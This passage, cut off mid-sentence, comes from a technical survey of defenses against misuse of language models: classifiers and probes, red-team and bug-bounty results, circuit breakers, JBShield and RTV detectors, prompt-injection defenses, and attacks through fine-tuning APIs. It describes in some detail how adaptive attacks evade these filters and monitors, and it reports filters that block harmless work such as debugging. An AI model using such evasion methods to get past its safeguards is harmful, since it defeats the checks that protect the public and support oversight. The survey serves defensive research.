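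Probes and text classifiers also tend to make different mistakes, so they are more useful together. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku-based classifier. The service then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the formula above gives about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier 0.43. The researchers report the same eightfold reduction in compute.

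### What the red-teamers broke

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk break.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Customer requests refused | Attack queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks covering all eight questions |
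|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The rebuilt 2025 design's refusal rate was already far below the original's 0.38%, so most of the drop in refusals came before the exchange classifier or the probe was added. The drop in cost came from the final design. If the rebuilt system added about 23% to the cost of running the model, as the original did, the final one would add less than 1%.

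Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours to find. On the rebuilt 2025 system, four breaks covered all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each. Only one break of the exchange classifier covered all eight questions, and it took 100 hours.

The newer systems seem stronger than the 2025 design. Together they had 8 high-risk breaks in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the 2025 design's rate. But we can't tell from the table which of the newer systems is strongest. The final system had one break in 198,000 queries, and we would expect fewer than two even at the exchange classifier's rate. These comparisons also assume that queries are independent and red-teamers are equally skilled, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through.

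The counts of zero also apply only to the paid program. Expert red-teamers outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A few thousand hours of mostly manual work may be weak evidence of how well a defense would resist an attacker who automates the search.

Later tests had similar results. A public bug bounty, a program that pays people who report flaws, drew about 100,000 attempts on Claude Fable 5 over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media reports that participants found no universal jailbreaks, but two that worked only on particular tasks. In Anthropic's automated test of hacking requests, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attackers could go back and try another approach whenever the system blocked them.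 Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

OpenAI gave four private red-teaming companies grey-box access to GPT-6 Astra, including information about which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Its automated testers had an advantage over outside attackers because they had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safety rules. One measured part of the work used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours.

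A public service should make its refusals look the same whichever layer blocked the request, as *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) recommends. Otherwise, an attacker can tell which layer blocked the request and work on one layer at a time.

### False refusals depend on the subject

The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ would have refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals was probably lower. But few customers ask about anything close to nuclear or chemical weapons. Harmful requests are harder to tell from harmless ones in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws in software.

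Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it would rather allow, which it calls the "safety margin." It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The filters are meant to block clearly criminal uses, such as writing ransomware, and much professional security testing, such as developing exploits. They also block a large fraction of lower-risk work and occasionally harmless tasks such as debugging.

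When a filter is triggered, the conversation switches from Fable 5 to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. According to early usage data in SecurityWeek, this happened in at most 5% of sessions. One session can contain many requests, so the figure isn't directly comparable with one in 2,000. Users in some fields notice the filters far more than others do. thezvi describes the range of biology questions that trigger the switch as "sometimes comically" broad.

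An outside test of GPT-6 Astra shows the same trade-off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that the guarded model refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. The test questions were much closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful than ordinary traffic is.

### How long expert testers need

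The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Testers needed 10 minutes for the first model, because a publicly known jailbreak worked on it, and more than 7 hours for the second, because they had to develop a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

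AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The answers its testers got with these jailbreaks were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The safeguards did add hours to the testers' work, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

Other subjects had weaker protection. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reported jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

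By May 2026, the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what may be the same test, in which the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

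The 6-hour figure is for a different subject from the earlier 10 minutes and 7 hours, so the three figures don't show that progress has levelled off. Compared with the 10 minutes that Davies gave for content outside biology, six hours looks like a large improvement in protection against hacking requests. That comparison is also rough, because the systems differ and AISI's methods improve too.

AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability accounting for only about 10% of the variation between models. Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into building and testing its defenses, so we shouldn't expect safeguards to improve just because models become more capable.

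### Whether jailbroken models keep their abilities

Some earlier researchers hoped that jailbreaks would also make a model's answers less accurate, because a model that has to decode a disguised request and disguise its answer may have less capacity left to get the answer right. The scores for Claude Opus 4 above suggest this happens. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it still happens in stronger models. They ran five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, as a stand-in for harmful knowledge. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

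When jailbroken, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. Part of the reason is that stronger models can decode disguises that weaker ones can't. On every set of questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

The losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, scores fell by 21.8% on the set that demanded the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the set that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test of a longer task, jailbreaks cut the performance of an agent running a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by an average of 40%. Attackers who want the model to carry out a complicated project may therefore still lose a lot of its capability, though those who want facts lose little.

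The averages also include many jailbreaks that would fail in practice, since most of the 28 rarely got past Anthropic's current filter. On 25 harmful biology requests, the strongest automated black-box attack evaded deployed classifiers 92–100% of the time with under 5% loss of capability. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to deploy shouldn't count on jailbreaks making it less useful. That seems right, and it leaves a provider more dependent on limiting how many attempts an attacker gets.

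### Accounts, rate limits and bans

Automated searches for jailbreaks need many attempts, and the filters catch most of the early ones. A provider can use those failures against the attacker. In an invented example, a search triggers the filters 100,000 times before it succeeds, and the provider bans any account after 50 flags. The attacker needs

100,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000 accounts.

If an account costs $2 to set up with a throwaway email address and payment card, the search costs $4,000 in accounts. If the provider starts checking identity documents and a usable false identity costs $50, the same search costs $100,000, or 25 times as much, even though the filter is no more accurate.

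Rate limits slow attackers down by capping how many requests an account can send in a given time. If a new account can send 100 requests a day and the filters flag half of them, each account lasts one day. An attacker running 20 accounts at a time then needs 100 days to send 200,000 requests. In that time, the provider may fix the weakness, or notice that the accounts resemble each other and ban them together.

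A stricter limit isn't always better, because honest customers collect flags at very different rates. At one flag per 2,000 requests, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests a month would take more than eight years to collect 50 flags, but a company that passes along 100,000 requests a day from its own users would collect 50 on the first day. OpenAI therefore lets companies attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. Someone who works in virology or security will also collect flags much faster than the average customer, which is a reason to review accounts before banning them.

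These calculations assume that the attacker has to search for a jailbreak on the provider's service. An attacker who has already developed one elsewhere may need only a few accounts.

### Patching

A provider can also fix a jailbreak after someone finds it. Anthropic invites security researchers to report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 and has drafted a five-level scale for rating them. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that reveals a software flaw every scanner already detects rates zero, even if it overrode all the model's rules.

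OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a round-the-clock response team and tests for whether old jailbreaks have started working again. The company still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. Patching can't remove jailbreaks nobody has reported or take back answers an attacker already has.

Patching a jailbreak or banning an account can still interrupt a long project. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful reply than about repeated help, because it expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need advice at many stages. Losing that help halfway through could leave the person stuck. The argument is weaker for a cyberattack, where one working exploit may be enough.

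AISI argues that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls over time, so models with dangerous abilities will eventually become cheap to build whatever the leading companies do. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still, in its view, give defenders time to prepare.

### More access for vetted users

Strict filters hinder people with good reasons to do risky work, so providers have begun to offer these users a separate version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that trusted users of the previous version, Mythos 5, included partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for cybersecurity companies.

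OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Daybreak Blue. Organizations apply for their teams, individuals verify their identity, and members have to turn on stronger protection for their accounts. On tasks that involved writing a small exploit to prove that a flaw was real, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The program doesn't remove the filters. Even for approved users, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of less restricted hacking requests.

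Vetting lets a provider set strict limits for users it doesn't know while still serving some professionals. It also makes approved accounts worth stealing, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for. A provider can grant vetted access gradually, as part of a staged release, and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

### Private copies

An attacker who runs a private copy of the model faces none of these controls. Even a probe, which reads the model's own activations, is separate software that the attacker can leave out.

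In the example above, the attacker needed 2,000 accounts to make 100,000 failed attempts. With a private copy of the model, the same attempts need no accounts. Nobody counts the failures or asks for identification, and the only limit on speed is the attacker's hardware. The developer can't patch the copy, so a jailbreak that works on it will keep working. The attacker may not even need a jailbreak, since anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals directly.

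An attacker who steals a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters. A company that relies on filters to keep a dangerous model safe must therefore also keep the weights secret. OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and restricts access to them, which protects both its business and the value of its filters.

Filters can still be useful with an open-weight model if the person running it wants them. For example, a school that runs a downloaded model on its own server gives students only black-box access, so a student who tries a jailbreak found online has to get past the school's filter.

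McKenzie and colleagues tested this arrangement with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They added filters made from Gemma 2, another open-weight model, which they prompted with a few examples rather than trained for the job. On a set of clearly dangerous requests, three ordinary black-box attacks succeeded 0% of the time. The filters also did better than ShieldGemma, a version of Gemma 2 that Google had trained for filtering.

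The researchers set all the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which they acknowledge is too many for most products. The Gemma 2 filters also did much worse against an attack designed for them. A deployer who chooses to run a free filter can therefore expect it to stop common jailbreaks and refuse some harmless requests, but not to stop a skilled attacker who knows how it works.

Activation patterns differ between models, and OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each one. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model should also test whether a probe supplied with the original still works on the fine-tuned version.

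Publishing better filters would help these companies, but it could weaken hosted services that use similar ones. McKenzie and colleagues advise providers not to release their filters or close relatives of them, because attackers could practice on the public version undetected. A developer that wants to help companies willing to use filters can reduce this risk by publishing one that differs substantially from the filter it uses on its own service.

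## Defenses built on the model's internal activations

A jailbreak can be worded in many ways, but a harmful answer still depends on certain activations in the model. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on this when they run probes on their hosted models. Other researchers build in-weights defenses by training the model so that those activations no longer lead to a usable answer. Others build detectors that run separately from the model and compare a request's activations with those of known jailbreaks.

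### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed scrambling the activations that produce harmful answers. Circuit breakers disrupt the harmful answer itself, whereas refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins.

The method compares a frozen copy of the model with a copy in training. On a harmful text x, training lowers

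max(0, cos(a₀(x), a(x))),

where a₀(x) and a(x) are the activations of the frozen copy and the copy in training. The cosine reaches 0 when the new activations are unrelated to the old ones, and training then stops pushing them apart. On an ordinary conversation z, training lowers the distance

‖a₀(z) − a(z)‖,

which preserves the model's normal behavior. At first only the harmful texts count, and the balance shifts until both kinds of text count equally.

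A model that already refuses harmful requests produces refusal activations in response to them, and those are the wrong ones to scramble. The researchers therefore deleted the requests from many examples and kept only the harmful answers.

If a reply heads toward harmful content, the finished model's activations deviate from their normal pattern and the text tends to become incoherent. This happens without any check for harm while the model runs. In one example, the activations began to deviate while the model was still processing a harmful opening to its reply that the researchers had written.

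The training took 20 minutes on one A100, a data-center graphics processor, and adds no computation afterward. Scores on standard ability tests fell by less than 1%. But Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, refused 6.2% of harmless conversations after the training, up from 2.2%. The researchers reported these attack success rates for the same model:

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Access needed | Before | With circuit breakers |
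|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent prompts refined by another language model (PAIR) | Black-box | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Writing the opening of the reply | Grey-box | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Gradient-guided prompts | Read-only white-box | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Optimized numbers in place of words | Read-only white-box, running the model directly | 80.4% | 9.6% |

The attack in the last row works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token. An attacker who runs the model can feed it embeddings that don't match any token.

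Circuit breakers gave the smallest proportional benefit against PAIR, the attack that needs the least access. *JBShield*, a 2025 paper on a detector described below, lists PAIR as needing only about 20 queries to the target model.

Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping any reply that a small probe flagged. They set the probe to refuse as many harmless conversations as the circuit breakers did. Across five tests on Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 32.6% to 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers didn't know about the probe, so 6.8% may understate how often informed attackers would succeed. Still, a provider could get much of the benefit of circuit breakers without retraining its model.

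Some services let developers force replies into a fixed format, and attackers can misuse this control. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) reports that circuit breakers cut the success rate of one such grey-box attack from 84% to 32% on 50 requests, and that of a black-box prompt attack from 82% to 6%. Combining the two kinds of attack weakened the defense, because the prompt's framing kept the harmful activations from forming and the forced format then led the model through the harmful answer.

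### Latent adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, a developer searches for prompts that jailbreak the model, trains it to refuse them, and repeats. Latent adversarial training uses the same loop but searches for changes to the model's activations instead of the prompt, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. A single change to the activations may have the same effect as many prompts that nobody has thought of.

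Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version aimed at specific harmful answers. Let f be the part of the model that turns a request x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into a reply. The search looks for a small change δ that makes a harmful reply h likely, by lowering

L(g(f(x) + δ), h), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

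L is low when the model gives the reply a high probability, and ε limits the size of the change. The developer then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower

L(g(f(x) + δ), r),

where r is a refusal. The model learns to refuse even when its activations are pushed toward compliance. As with circuit breakers, nothing has to trigger the defense when the model runs.

The full defense combined changes to activations at four layers with refusal training and a similar search over embeddings. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that write the opening of the reply succeeded 48.8% of the time before any of this training, 13.5% after extra refusal training alone, and 6.8% after the full combination. For gradient-guided prompts, the figures were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the extra refusal training.

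The combination used about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. This is low for adversarial training. A rival method that searches for actual prompts used over 700 times as much as the combination. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult. These jailbreaks may have worked because a prompt can change the activations by more than ε, or in a way the search did not cover.

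### Stronger attacks on circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues hadn't designed most of their test attacks specifically to beat circuit breakers. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made three changes to the embedding attack and raised its success rate on the two published models from 9.6% and 15.7% to 100% on both.

A chat service accepts only text, so its customers can't use an embedding attack. But in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues also reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers using text prompts, without the target's gradients. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreaks, and gave it a description of the defense. For each request, the attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts, and it received a score after each attempt. Part of the score came from the target's token probabilities,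 so the attack needed grey-box access.

Of the 12 defenses in that study, only circuit breakers operate on activations. Ten of the other 11 deal with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a model processes for a user. Results for nine of the 12 appear below.

| Defense | How it works | Success of earlier attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Access used |
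|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Scrambles harmful activations | 3.8–9.8% | 100% | Grey-box |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 2% | 96% | Black-box |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | Black-box |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | Black-box |
| Protect AI | Filters text | 15% | 90% | Grey-box |
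| PromptGuard | Filters text | 26% | 94% | Grey-box |
| Model Armor | Filters text | 28% | 90% | Grey-box |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0% | 71% | Grey-box |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | Black-box |

The earlier figures for circuit breakers and MetaSecAlign come from their developers. The rest come from a standard attack that Nasr and colleagues ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with each defense in place. The attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defense, so several defenses barely helped even against an old attack. The researchers also beat two other prompt-injection defenses, StruQ and Data Sentinel, in every case they tried. RPO, which adds optimized safety text to the prompt to stop jailbreaks, failed on 98% of requests.

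PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. MELON depends partly on a hidden prompt. On another model, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The competition covered only prompt injection, so we can't infer from it how well people would do against circuit breakers.

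Counting a defense as broken after one success can also hide how much work it adds for attackers. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON and 0.4% with it, so someone making similar attempts would need about 28 times as many to succeed. The evidence is mixed, though, because in another scenario people succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it.

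Nasr and colleagues compare circuit breakers to early defenses for image classifiers, which were trained on fixed sets of attacks and failed against new ones. They say that only training that keeps searching for new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. Latent adversarial training runs such a search, but it wasn't among the 12 defenses they tested. Its low attack success rates come from tests that didn't include the attack that broke circuit breakers.

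### JBShield

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) described a detector based on two directions in a model's activations. The "toxic" direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates disguised harmful requests from plain ones. The researchers found that a jailbreak usually leaves the toxic signal in place and adds a second signal that pushes the model to comply.

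To check a request, JBShield takes the activations h at its last token, at a layer chosen for each direction, and computes two scores:

toxic score = cos(h − average for harmless requests, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(h − average for harmful requests, jailbreak direction)

The defense flags the request as a jailbreak only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A mitigation step can then strengthen the toxic signal and weaken the jailbreak signal, so that the model writes its own safe reply.

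JBShield needs only 90 example prompts and no extra run of the model, and it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than 2%. But it needs a new set of examples for each type of jailbreak, and it raised many false alarms on some models. When the researchers replaced the harmful request in each of 850 role-play jailbreaks with a harmless one, JBShield still flagged 81% of the altered prompts on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, but only 7% on Llama-3-8B.

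Zhang and colleagues reported that JBShield cut the average success rate of nine attacks across five models from 61% to 2%. They also tried three attacks adapted to the defense, and none succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

Derya and Sunar attacked the same model with a stronger adaptive method in *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026). JBShield flags a prompt only when two scores are both high, so an attacker has to lower only one. Their gradient-guided search lowered the toxic score and weakened the model's refusal.

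The search produced an attack for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and the detector missed all 88 because the toxic score stayed below its threshold. The attack succeeded on 47 of the 88 (53.4%), while a judge didn't rate the model's answers to the rest as harmful. With the mitigation step, which responds to each score separately, the success rate was 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind gave success rates from 43.6% to 64.1%. Derya and Sunar couldn't repeat the original adaptive tests because the *JBShield* paper lacked details and the code for those tests was unpublished.

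They then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It measures how closely the activations match the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers, f. RTV compares these with the usual pattern for harmless requests and the usual pattern for plain harmful ones. Its distance from each pattern is

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where μ is the pattern's average and Σ describes how the 15 numbers normally vary together. RTV flags a request when even the smaller of the two distances is too large. It lets plain harmful requests through, since the model should refuse those anyway, and looks for requests that resemble neither group.

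RTV adds very little computation and needs no examples of jailbreaks. With its threshold set for about 5% false alarms, it caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had developed against JBShield. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 81% of them.

The researchers next designed two attacks on RTV itself, with full knowledge of its calibration and threshold. The better one succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. The attacker has to change the activations in the direction RTV measures to weaken a refusal, and that change makes the request look unusual.

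These results come from one small model, and RTV's inventors chose the attacks themselves. They didn't test RTV with an embedding attack. According to Derya and Sunar, such attacks have beaten other detectors that use the same kind of distance, though those detectors work on raw activations.

RTV did worst against fluent black-box jailbreaks, catching 58% of PAIR prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield. The comparison slightly favors JBShield, which was given examples of each type of jailbreak in advance. Still, an attacker who can write natural-sounding prompts may not need to know anything about RTV to evade it.

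A false alarm rate of 5% is about 100 times the share of requests that Anthropic's final filter would have refused in its trial. RTV might work better as a first check that sends suspicious requests to a slower classifier, as Anthropic's probe does.

### Surviving a white-box test

Derya and Sunar let their attacker read the weights, activations, gradients and every setting of the detector. The attacker could add text to the request but couldn't change the weights or the detector. These rules suit a hosted model, because the provider controls both.

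Ordinary customers of a hosted model can't see its gradients, and Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that embedding attacks matter mainly for open models. But they argue that these attacks are still a useful sanity check for hosted ones. An attacker with gradients can also use every attack that works without them, so if the best white-box attack rarely succeeds, weaker attackers should do no better. This result also holds if the detector's settings leak.

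Embedding attacks are especially useful for testing defenses on models that customers can reach only through text. Every text prompt corresponds to some set of embeddings, so a defense that withstood every embedding attack would also withstand every prompt. A defense that fails the test may still stop text prompts, because the successful embeddings may not match any text a customer could send. Circuit breakers, however, have also failed against text prompts.

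The limit applies only to the best possible attack, and testers may not find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites security researcher Nicholas Carlini's warning that it's unclear how to check whether a model resists all text jailbreaks, because searching through possible texts is so hard. With RTV, the white-box attack succeeded on 7% of requests, yet the detector missed 42% of PAIR prompts. Some of those prompts may not have produced harmful answers, but 7% isn't a safe upper limit for black-box attackers. Testers should run the simpler attacks too and report the highest success rate.

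### Surviving release

Good white-box test results for JBShield or RTV are little evidence that either would protect a model whose weights are released. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out either defense, like any other filter.

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training remain in a downloaded model, but downloading it lets the attacker use embedding attacks or retrain it. If the original version without these defenses is also public, as with Llama-3-8B, the attacker can use that instead.

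*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) gives some evidence on how easily circuit breakers can be removed. The researchers hid an ability behind a password and used circuit breakers to strengthen the lock. Their main method for recovering the ability worked almost completely on the ordinary lock but failed on the stronger one. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the ability.

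However, the model still had the ability, since it performed almost normally when given the password. Removing the small set of weights that held the circuit breakers also restored the ordinary password lock. A developer can make those weights harder to remove by merging them into the rest of the model before release. The 19% result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment with a hidden test ability, and someone determined to retrain a released model could try more data and other methods.

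## Defenses when the provider lets customers fine-tune the model

Hosted fine-tuning, in which the provider trains a model on a customer's examples but keeps the weights, lets businesses teach a model a house style, a fixed format or a specialized task. Attackers can also use it to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported that fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

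### From upload to serving

The customer starts by uploading a file of example requests, each paired with the reply the model should give. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The provider can screen the file before training begins. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how the Azure cloud service did this in 2025. The job failed if the filter found violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity, and customers couldn't change the thresholds. The listed categories don't include hacking.

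When the provider then trains the model, it can mix safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, into the customer's data, or limit how far training moves the model from its original behavior.

The provider then checks the finished model for safety. Azure simulated conversations with the model and refused to deploy it if too many of its replies were harmful. Once a model passes and is deployed, the provider can apply the same filters and account controls that protect its other models. On Microsoft's service, the customer can send requests to the customized model but can't download it.

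### Protecting refusals during training

Many training-time defenses add a penalty to the quantity that training lowers. A simple version is

L(customer's examples) + λ × D(new model, original model),

where L measures how poorly the model reproduces the customer's examples and D measures how much its behavior has changed. A larger λ protects refusals better but makes the customer's task harder to learn. Qi and colleagues, who found that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens, proposed applying a strong constraint to those tokens and a weaker one to the rest of the reply. *Antibody* (2026) instead reduces the influence of harmful examples on the weights, so the provider doesn't have to find and delete each one.

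These defenses can stop working as training continues. In tests reported in *Safety Anchor* (2026), some failed by the fifth pass through the data. The paper's own method, which relies on a set of reference prompts held by the provider, lasted for 50 passes. This result is useful to a provider, which can also cap the number of passes.

A provider can also harden the model before any customer fine-tunes it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines a method that makes the model's activations more stable with one that weakens the effect of harmful training on its weights. The provider does the work once and doesn't need to see the customer's data. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that only this early hardening can also protect a released model, because defenses applied during or after fine-tuning need a provider who controls the process.

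### Why screening single examples isn't enough

A data filter usually scores each example separately and rejects the file if too many score badly, but the model learns from the whole file. If a travel company submits a thousand polite hotel recommendations, all for the same chain, no single one looks biased, but together they teach the model to favor that chain. Harmful training data can also look harmless one example at a time. Even data submitted without harmful intent can do damage. For example, training Llama-2-7B to summarize conversations weakened its refusals.

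Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that filters judging one item at a time can't stop every attack, however accurate they are. In their attacks, every training example and every later exchange with the customized model was harmless when read alone, so such a filter had nothing to detect. The argument depends on the provider allowing some harmless requests about harmful text, such as translating or classifying it. A provider could forbid those requests, but it would lose customers such as forum moderators.

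The researchers tested the attacks on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, using about 1,000 training examples. The fine-tuned model correctly answered 98.4% of multiple-choice questions about a prohibited subject. When the researchers added their own monitor to flag both rule violations and anything suspicious, one attack still succeeded 96.7% of the time and the other 82.0%. The same monitor was reasonably effective against two older attacks, blocking 66–77% of their exchanges.

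The researchers didn't test long answers, and picking the right option from a list is much easier than writing out a long procedure. They also don't consider their attack the most practical one. Their result is best read as a limit on one kind of defense. It doesn't show how well a provider could do by examining many examples together, which is harder because training files can be very large and an attacker can add unrelated material.

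The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that combining several defenses catches openly harmful data. But one disguised attack on GPT-4 got past data screening, safety examples added to the training data, a test of the finished model, and output filters. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) describes an attack that beat layered defenses while controlling only the training data, with reported success rates above 97% on OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

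### Auditing the finished model

A provider can compare the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned one. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to an auditor built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The auditor read examples, questioned both models and rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight attacks that ordinary data filters had missed and on each of five harmless fine-tuned models.

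| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The training file and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the training file | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole file and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

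The standard test did poorly because many of these models misbehave only when a request takes a particular form. An auditor that has read the training file can guess the form and try it. The summary helped the auditor find a small amount of harmful data in a large file.

The best detection rate, 56.2%, is fragile because it allows a 1% false alarm rate, which is just one of the 100 audits of harmless models. Setting the threshold high enough to avoid that false alarm cuts detection to 6.2%. Repeating the audit may be a better way to reduce errors. When another auditor reviewed the reports of ten separate audits, using only the training file and both models, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

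Some of the models flagged by mistake had still become less safe. One, trained on harmless text in Kashmiri, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. A provider that finds this kind of damage should probably repair the model rather than ban the customer.

When attacks are rare, even an auditor with a low false alarm rate can flag more honest jobs than malicious ones. If a provider received 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and ten were malicious, an auditor with the rates above would flag about six of the malicious jobs and 100 of the honest ones. Reviewers could check those 106 jobs, but if the provider automatically banned every flagged customer, about 94% of the bans would be wrong.

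Another approach looks for changes in the model's activations, so the auditor doesn't have to guess how to trigger the harmful behavior. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the original and customized models and computes a score for each prompt x:

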